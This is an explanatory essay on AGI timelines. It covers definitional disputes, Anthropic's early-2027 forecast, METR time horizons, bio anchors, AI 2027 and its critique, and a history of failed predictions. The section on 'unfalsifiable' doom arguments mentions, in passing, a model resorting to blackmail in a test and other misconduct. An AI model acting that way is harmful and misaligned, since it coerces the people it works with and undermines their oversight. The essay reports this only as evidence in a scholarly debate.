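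A loose term gives the same freedom to people who deny that AGI has arrived. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales promised to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right about Astra, but if any single gap is enough, a determined critic can keep denying that AGI has arrived for a very long time. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts outward. It singles out Gary Marcus, who replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had helped to write the ten-ability definition, but in the argument over Astra he relied on ten requirements from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. One of them is writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which very few well-educated adults could do. Such a demanding list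 is fine in a bet, because both sides have accepted it in advance. Substituting it for an easier definition after a system has started to do well would be moving the goalposts.

A loose definition of AGI lets forecasters claim success as well as escape failure, though people usually accuse them of the latter. Suppose one person predicted in 2023 that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026, and another predicted that it would not arrive before 2030. If neither wrote down any criteria, the first can now quote Huang and the second can quote Halperin, and both can claim to have been right about the same model.

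OpenAI once agreed with Microsoft on a profit test for AGI, but it can now use the term without having to prove anything to a partner. At the Astra briefing, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes these remarks from the technology site The New Stack.

Halperin prefers to test for AGI using real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real rates, so if investors expected growth of 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%. Roytburg reports that real rates have risen three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but that they hardly moved in response to Astra. An advantage of this test is that nobody can redefine a bond yield.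 But it measures what investors expect AI to do to the economy, and they could fail to notice an AGI or correctly judge that it would take years to affect growth.

### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Its head, Dario Amodei, had summed up powerful AI in an essay as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone on a task for days or weeks, use a computer as a remote employee does, and run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

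This is more specific than most company statements, but it doesn't tell anyone how to check whether the geniuses have arrived. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which an author at that AI safety organisation wrote in the autumn of 2025, tries to supply the missing part. The author reasoned that AI fitting Amodei's description should be able to do three things:

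- carry out AI research with little or no human help, at least about as fast as it would advance with human researchers;
- do nearly all the remote scientific work of any given company or laboratory, in most relevant fields;
- do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI obviously cannot do any of these by the start of July 2027, the author would consider the prediction clearly false. This rule is generous to Anthropic, because success at one of the three would avoid that verdict but would not show that the prediction had come true. The author prefers to rely on the automation of AI research, since employees of AI companies should be able to tell whether it has happened. Outsiders might have to wait to find out if a company kept its best system to itself.

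Anthropic had also left out a probability. Phrases such as "we expect" suggested more than 50%, while words like "could" suggested perhaps 25%. The author settled on about 50% for Anthropic's forecast but personally estimated about 6%. The personal estimate was lower mainly because the length of the software tasks AI could complete had been growing steadily, but not nearly fast enough to reach full automation by early 2027.

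The result will not refute either forecast in Popper's sense, but it will favour one over the other. Suppose an onlooker begins with equal trust in both. If powerful AI arrives on time, Bayes' theorem raises their confidence in the 50% forecast to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.06), or about 89%. If it does not, their confidence in the 6% forecast rises to 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.50), or about 65%. A miss would therefore be fairly mild evidence against Anthropic's way of thinking, while a hit would be strong evidence against Redwood's. The author agrees about a miss, warning readers not to conclude too much from one failed prediction at 50%, but insists that the prediction's proponents should admit the failure.

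To test the forecast before 2027, the author also worked out what Anthropic should expect in the meantime by compressing the timeline in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length.

| Date | What should have happened if powerful AI is due in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as productive and usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as productive; tasks that take two weeks |
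| September 2026 | About 5 times as productive; tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all or virtually all AI research |

Anthropic never endorsed these milestones, so missing one would embarrass the company less than missing one of its own. Amodei had earlier predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. The Redwood author believes this did not come true, though the situation is complicated, and thinks it was a poor choice of measure anyway. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude sped them up by only 20–40% at a time when it probably wrote most of the code they committed, so the share of code written by AI can be checked but is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up the work.

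As of early December 2026, Anthropic's prediction is still open, and Redwood's deadline is nearly seven months away. The prediction was about AI in general, so other companies' achievements count towards it. Amodei's description included proving unsolved mathematical theorems, and OpenAI has announced that one of its internal models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the research priorities and judged the results, so OpenAI's AI research was not fully automated at that point.

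The 6% now looks too low for at least one of Redwood's three conditions, the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project's latest central estimates for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, a similar milestone, fall on both sides of Redwood's deadline. Nobel-level ability across most fields is harder to reach, so Anthropic could still be wrong about the rest even if AI research is automated on time.

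### Warnings that make no early predictions

People who think AGI will be disastrous face a similar complaint. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods would give a superintelligent AI strange goals that nobody intended, and that it would kill everyone in pursuing them. Their critics ask what this theory predicts about weaker systems that people can already study, rather than demanding to see a superintelligence kill people first. If it predicts nothing about those systems, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". The critics founded the AI company Mechanize and have been told that their work there will destroy the world.

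Barnett and colleagues' best example is friendly behaviour, which Yudkowsky and Soares discount because companies train chatbots to seem friendly whatever the chatbots' underlying goals. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could discount a coworker's homemade cookies in the same way, since they might be part of a plot to poison the office. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour, such as a model resorting to blackmail in a test, as support for their theory.

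When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader replied that many arguments about AI risk are logical rather than empirical. There are reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems, so its absence from today's models proves little. This is a good answer to anyone who treats friendly chatbots as a refutation, because if training produces friendly talk whether or not the theory is true, such talk should not change one's confidence in it. Evidence could still count against the theory, since its logic starts from premises about what training does to a neural network, and researchers can investigate those now.

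Barnett and colleagues also weaken their own charge that the theory is unfalsifiable. They argue that the blackmail and other misconduct look human rather than alien, and that AI systems given new powers rarely plot against anyone, contrary to what the theory would most naturally predict. If so, the theory makes predictions that are failing, which would make it false rather than unfalsifiable. Their complaint applies better to how Yudkowsky and Soares handle evidence than to the theory itself. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer it by naming in advance some behaviour that they expect in the next generation of models and that a more optimistic researcher does not.

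Even then, the central claim would be an odd fit for Popper's criterion of falsifiability. It is falsifiable, because building a superintelligence and surviving would refute it, but if it is correct, nobody will be alive to record the result.

### A checklist for forecasters

A forecast of AGI that could turn out wrong needs the following:

1. A milestone worded so that someone who disagrees with the forecaster would accept it as the terms of a bet. The wording should cover whether physical work counts, which tools the AI may use and how much human help it may have.
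2. A last date, after which the milestone has not been met.
3. A probability for that date, in figures, since "we expect" and "could" leave readers guessing.
4. A judge other than the forecaster or the company that built the system, and a rule for systems that a company keeps secret.
5. At least one earlier milestone that people who expect AGI much later would bet against.
6. A statement, published with the forecast, of what the forecaster will conclude if the date passes.

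## Are the numbers in AGI timelines measured or guessed?

Unlike Harold Camping, most AGI forecasters start with a relevant quantity they can measure, such as the price of computing or the length of task an AI can finish. They project it forward to the level they think AGI, or some step towards it, will require. Other people can check the trend, but the required level is much harder to check because there is no agreed example of AGI to measure.

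### A trend and a threshold

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, produces the measurement that recent forecasters have used most. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them or estimates how long they would take. An AI then attempts the same tasks. AIs complete nearly all the tasks that take a person under a minute and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates to find the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and calls this length the AI's time horizon. Task length is the time a person needs, so an AI with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

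In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

To get a date from this trend, a forecaster has to choose a threshold. Suppose, in round numbers, that the horizon is 24 hours and doubles every four months, and that AI could replace a company's programmers once the horizon reached one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The wait is then

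4 × log₂(2,000 / 24) = 25.5 months.

If the job required ten work-years, the wait would be about 39 months. METR can measure the 24 hours and the four-month doubling time, with some error, but no measurement yet shows which threshold is right. The forecaster must also decide whether the doubling time will stay the same. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the waits would fall to about 20 and 26 months.

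### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 forecasters had no time horizons to extrapolate. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy used the brain as a reference point instead. Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated in five steps when somebody would be able to afford to train transformative AI.

1. Estimate how many calculations the human brain performs each second. Cotra's central figure was about 10¹⁵, from a colleague's review in which plausible values ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.
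2. Estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. Cotra made six estimates, called anchors. The lowest was the computing that one brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ calculations. The highest was all the computing that animals' nervous systems did in the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹.
3. Give each anchor a weight according to how plausible it seems. The childhood anchor got 5% and the evolution anchor 10%.
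4. Lower the requirement each year, because better algorithms do the same work with less computing.
5. Project how much computing the richest developer could buy each year, from the price of chips and the developer's willingness to spend. Transformative AI becomes likely once this exceeds the requirement.

The median was around 2050. Chip prices and past spending are on record, but choosing among the anchors requires judgement, and the anchors span seventeen powers of ten.

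Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use both energy and calculations differently, so we can learn little from the brain's speed about how many calculations an AGI needs, which depends on designs that nobody has invented yet. At best, the brain gives a loose upper limit on the computing needed for general intelligence, and only for someone who knew how to use the computing as well as evolution did.

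In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, compares Cotra's inputs with what happened. He finds that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres, but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra had put it at 30% a year, and it turned out to be about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%.

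The wrong input was therefore one that researchers can measure, not the estimate of the brain. Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" into it, and she had only one earlier study to go on. The error gives Yudkowsky some support, since better methods reduced the computing needed much faster than Cotra assumed. It doesn't show whether any of the anchors was right, because nobody yet knows how much computing transformative AI takes.

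### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes its scenario as a best guess, informed by trends, war games and expert feedback. A separate timelines forecast, published with it, uses a "superhuman coder" as its milestone, meaning an AI as useful to a company as having 30 copies of each of its programmers, all working 30 times as fast. The simpler of the forecast's two methods went as follows.

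1. Start from a time horizon of 15 minutes, using a success rate of 80%, which is stricter than the usual 50%.
2. Assume that the first doubling takes about 4.5 months, with a likely range of 2.5 to 9.
3. Choose the shape of the curve. Eli Lifland gave 45% to steady doubling, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to a slowdown.
4. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central guess was ten years. His fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic's was a month and a half.
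5. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, then shorten the whole wait because AI will be helping with the research.
6. Repeat the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the ranges, which produces a spread of dates.

METR's data support the first two steps. The others depend mostly on judgement, and Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds differ by a factor of 80.

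In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained why he expected the doublings to speed up. He said that someone who can complete a hundred-year task has already learned to plan, notice mistakes and change course, so they need few new skills for a five-hundred-year task, whereas going from a one-minute task to a five-minute task may require many. He also argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. These are reasonable grounds for expecting acceleration at some point, but they don't establish how large it would be. Lifland recalled choosing the 10% because it seemed "roughly reasonable".

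The authors preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins by estimating when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. It then extends the time horizon from that date and adds time for obstacles the tests leave out, such as working on much larger programs.

They estimated how long the steps after coding would take by dividing the time people would need without AI by the expected speed-up from AI. In Lifland's illustration, three years of human work at five times the speed would take about seven months. The speed-ups came from surveys and rough calculations, and the years of human work came from Kokotajlo's ideas and Lifland's extrapolations of them.

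Kokotajlo already expected AGI in 2027 when the team began writing in 2024, before it had a model. His main reason was that he thought AI lacked little except practice at long tasks. METR did not publish its time horizons until spring 2025. By then Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, but the team kept the scenario in 2027, partly "because it would be annoying to change", as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* put it. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. But they also influenced him, and his median for AGI moved from the mid-2030s to about 2031 as he worked on them.

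### What titotal found in the code

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique after reading the code. The most damaging part concerned the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, an infinite number of doublings takes

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the start of 2029, even before allowing for AI's help with research. This would still be true if AI had started with a horizon of one nanosecond and a superhuman coder needed a horizon of a trillion years. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

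A curve that eventually becomes absurd can still be a good approximation for a few years. But only eleven data points were available to test whether this curve was the right one. When titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, both fitted well. By 2030, one had reached infinity and the other only a few months.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI was 3–30%.

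Other complaints concerned presentation. The authors showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code did not use it and relied instead on dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. They also shared a graph on social media as *AI 2027*'s prediction, although it did not come from the model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph did not represent a typical run of the model, that they should have explained the RE-Bench dates better, and that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary. They also withdrew an argument for acceleration that relied on companies releasing models sooner after training than they used to. As titotal had noticed, this change would make recent progress look faster than it was.

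AI Futures Project did not accept that a model should leave out everything that lacks data, or that forecasters should not adjust a fitted curve by judgement. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argued that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. The group still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. It first said the critique would not move its median much, but Lifland later added that it might.

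titotal's critique doesn't show that 2027 was impossible, or even unlikely. It does show that the model gave little independent reason to prefer 2027 to 2032, because someone with different intuitions could have got a different date from the same data. Lifland largely accepts this. When AXRP's interviewer asked whether a curve that fitted the past and reached infinity in 2045 would be just as legitimate, he called the dependence on intuition "an unavoidable problem" until people can agree on a trend and on what its levels mean.

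The authors later found a serious error themselves. They had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast, but each improvement makes the next harder to find. In December 2025 they released a new model, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the difference to a smaller predicted speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated.

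### The AI Futures Model

The new model forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computing used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. It first uses the record since the early 2010s to estimate how much a given amount of research has improved that efficiency. It then projects computing, staff and the contribution of AI itself, allowing for diminishing returns, to find the date when effective compute reaches the level an automated coder would need. By August 2026 the model had three ways of setting that level.

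**Time horizon.** The AI Futures Project still extends METR's trend to a threshold. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 because of new data. Kokotajlo also cut his threshold from three years to one, based on impression. The project now doubts whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

**Coding uplift.** Uplift is how much faster AI makes programmers, so an uplift of 2 means that they work twice as fast as they would without it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer this anchor and give a simple version of it. They assume that uplift minus 1, the part due to AI, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait from August 2026 is

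5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 21 months,

which gives May 2028. The 20 is a slightly lowered version of the 32 that the full model gives. The current uplift ought to be measurable, but the measurements disagree. METR's experiment found between 1.04 and 1.2, probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4, probably too high. With an uplift of 1.2 the same formula gives May 2029, and with 4 it gives September 2027.

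The doubling time is also partly a judgement. Anthropic's surveys implied two months, or about three and a half after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who felt that progress was slower.

Better measurements may be hard to get. AXRP's interviewer, who worked at METR at the time, said METR could no longer really measure uplift because nobody wanted to give up using AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead asked language models to estimate how long the work of 41 programmers on OpenAI's Codex would have taken without AI. By these estimates, 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats such estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the programmers would have built less or built something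 different.

**Revenue.** The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests and has been rising by about 15 points a year. The authors extend this relationship to the revenue they guess a company would have when it automated coding. They expect growth to slow, so they assume that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year for several years.

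The three anchors gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs each time and the three calculations share much of the same model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results. They concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

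Each author then adjusts the combined result by judgement. Lifland, for example, pushes his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. The authors' August 2026 forecasts for an automated coder, on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development, were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
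| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are more than two years apart, although they use the same model and have worked together for years.

The three models mix data and judgement as follows.

| Model | Inputs with data behind them | Inputs that are mainly judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Chip prices, past spending, one study of algorithmic progress | Which anchor applies and its weight, future spending |
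| AI 2027 forecast | Starting time horizon, past doubling times | Threshold, acceleration of the curve, obstacles beyond the tests |
| AI Futures Model | Time horizons, surveys and experiments on uplift, revenue, past growth in computing | Thresholds, weights of the three anchors, final adjustments |

### How good the measurements are

Even a well-measured time horizon depends on which tasks the testers chose. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks whose results are easy to check, and two to three times shorter on tasks from inside AI companies. The author had expected easy-to-check tasks to make only about a fourfold difference.

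*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend in time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's reports on their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 equals about 20 months of progress. Naam adds that the gap is growing. If so, the forecasts would be off by more than a fixed delay.

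Test tasks are tidier than real work, and forecasters can compensate by setting a higher threshold. This is partly why Lifland chose ten years. But the forecast then depends more on the threshold, which nobody can measure.

The evidence behind the AI Futures Project's latest change of mind also combines a measurement with a guess. From Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined test score, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a share it called a guess and very uncertain, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original rate gives about 1.7, which matches the speed-up from AI that Lifland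 and colleagues used in November to revise their forecasts.

Other readers of METR's findings were more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from medicine, law or engineering before it could outperform experts in those fields, and collecting that data could take years. Faster research at Anthropic gives someone who already expected this delay no reason to change their mind.

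### What a model adds to a guess

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, considers three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can count how often similar events have happened, as insurers do with car crashes, or calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. Human extinction by AI has no similar past cases and no such theory, which leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard estimates made this way as feelings presented as numbers. They add that nobody can establish how skilled a forecaster is at predicting events of this kind, and that governments should not impose burdensome restrictions based on such estimates.

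Narayanan and Kapoor were criticizing estimates of the probability of extinction, and their argument applies only partly to timelines. A timeline can draw on years of data about computing and test results, and people can check its predictions for next year. But they are right about the threshold, because no tested theory links a given time horizon or uplift to the automation of a whole profession, let alone to AGI, and a calculation that includes a guess can't be more reliable than the guess. A government that would act differently depending on whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2034 should not rely on the median of one of these models.

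A government that ignored the models would still have to assume something about when AGI might arrive, even if only that it need not prepare yet. An explicit model at least lets other people see which assumption produces which date. titotal could find the 10% and show how it affected the result because the code was public. Readers can also try their own assumptions. When one reader set the December 2025 model to steady doubling instead of acceleration, the forecast date for the automated coder moved to 2042.

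A model's forecasts can also be shown to be wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. The August 2026 model then underestimated progress. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, it gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that its developers inferred from METR's findings three months later. They said the model had been wrong and began looking for the faulty part.

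Numerology allows none of this, and in that respect Heaven's comparison fails, even for the weakest of these models.

The comparison to numerology does fit a single date quoted without its range of uncertainty. Quoted alone, "automated coder in January 2030" makes Lifland's August 2026 forecast sound precisely calculated, although the forecast gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

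## How often have dated predictions of human-level AI failed?

Every dated prediction of human-level AI that came due before 2026 failed, on any definition close to the usual one. But fewer have come due than critics sometimes imply. In the best-known collection, which covers predictions made up to 2012, the median predicted date is 2030, so at least half of the predictions could not have failed yet.

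### The founders' predictions

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell. In the talk, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

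In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus checked the progress of Simon and Newell's predictions two years before the deadline. Their chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. One expert had praised another program for finding a geometrical proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around the year 300.

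Simon made a broader prediction, that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Muehlhauser (2016), who for Open Philanthropy tracked down the originals of many early forecasts, traces it to a 1960 essay, which makes the deadline 1980, though lists of failed predictions often date the forecast to 1965. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the essay also says that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks that the essay's predictions about work have held up remarkably well.

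The context excuses Simon less than Muehlhauser suggests. A secretary can have a comparative advantage in typing even if his manager types faster, because her time is worth more on other work. People could likewise keep a comparative advantage over machines that did everything better, so Simon's claim about machines' capabilities was as strong as it sounds.

I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, changed his forecast for advanced AI several times. According to Muehlhauser, Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years, and in 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would be built in the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected it around 1994. Between 1959 and 1970 his central guess slipped by fifteen years,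 though the milestones were not quite the same.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | Missed; a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Machines take over the hardest scientific problems: "my guess" is 1978 | 1978 | Missed |
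| Good, 1965 | More probably than not, an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century" | 2000 | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, the problem of AI "will be substantially solved" | About 1997, if a generation is thirty years | Missed |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1978 | Missed, if he said it |
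| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in 1994, give or take ten years | 2004 | Missed |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million supercomputer with the processing power of a brain | 2010 | The hardware arrived; human-level AI did not |

Critics often quote the 1970 prediction by Minsky, who cofounded the AI laboratory at MIT, because it is the most extravagant. Darrach (1970) reported it in a *Life* magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, writing that Minsky had said it "with quiet certitude". Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and in the 1990s he called the quotation made up. There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled the robot Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also described watching Shakey push a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of its builders, said the team never gave him a demonstration because they were changing computers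 at the time.

On the other hand, Minsky liked to exaggerate. The journalist John Horgan (2026) recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* that when he went to interview Minsky in 1993, a former associate warned him about Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and advised asking three times whether he meant what he said. Minsky may have said something like the disputed quotation as a provocation, but it would still be a poor guide to what he believed, since three years before it he had allowed a whole generation. A fair list would leave the quotation out or mark it as disputed.

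The roboticist Moravec projected the growth of computing power well, but he wrongly supposed that intelligence would follow closely once the hardware was powerful enough. His book *Mind Children* compared the projected growth with an estimate of the brain's computing power. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that catalogues failures, lists his prediction as having failed in 2010 but acknowledges that the hardware arrived as he expected.

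Not everyone in the field was this optimistic. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. When Minsky made some bets about AI at a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years, and they were the only respondents who had not been proved wrong by 2022.

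Muehlhauser found a lull in these predictions after about 1973, when few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The collection he studied contains only three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992. The AI boom of the 1980s mainly concerned "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. In 1984, senior researchers coined the term "AI winter" to warn colleagues about promising too much.

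### Recent predictions, and two people who kept their dates

Elon Musk has been wrong about the date more than once. In July 2020 he said AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than the smartest human within two years, probably in 2025. In January 2026 he predicted it would arrive by the end of that year, or in 2027 at the latest.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
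|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, since 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Shane Legg, since 2009 | 50% chance of AGI | 2028 | Open |
| Musk, 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | Mid-2025 | Missed |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | April 2026 | Missed on any ordinary reading |
| Sam Altman, 2024 | Superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days" | Roughly 2030 to 2033 | Open, and hedged |
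| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for code in general |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | Missed for code in general, but hedged |
| Demis Hassabis, March 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Open |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2027 | Open |
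| Altman, August 2026 | OpenAI declares AGI internally | December 2026 | Open for a few more weeks |

People still disagree about what Amodei predicted about code. He said in March 2025 that "we are not far from the world" in which AI writes 90% of the code. That autumn he acknowledged that some people thought he had been wrong, but said the figure was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. He then qualified that claim when Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, questioned him.

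The natural reading is that he meant programming in general, because he was answering a question about jobs and spoke of "the code" without mentioning any company. On that reading he was wrong. Some readers had understood him to mean Anthropic's code from the start, because he introduced the prediction with "what we are finding". He was not predicting human-level AI, since he said in the same answer that people would still have to specify what programs should do and make the main design decisions. The miss therefore counts more against his sense of pace than against his later date for powerful AI.

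Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has predicted for decades that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and has called this one of his "key (and consistent)" predictions. He bet on it in 2002 against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor and repeated the date in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Legg, whose term "AGI" caught on, has said since 2009 that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he repeated that estimate in December 2025. His median date was about nineteen years away in 2009 and is now about two years away.

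Kurzweil and Legg are counterexamples to the claim that every believer in AGI keeps moving the date. But their consistency doesn't show that they are right, since neither date has arrived and someone who never changes a forecast may be ignoring evidence. People now remember these two partly because other forecasters have moved to similar dates. If enough people each pick a year and stick to it, a few will look farsighted as any given year approaches, whatever their methods.

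### The first systematic study

Famous quotations are a poor sample, since people remember the boldest ones. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first systematic study. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these predictions, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI.

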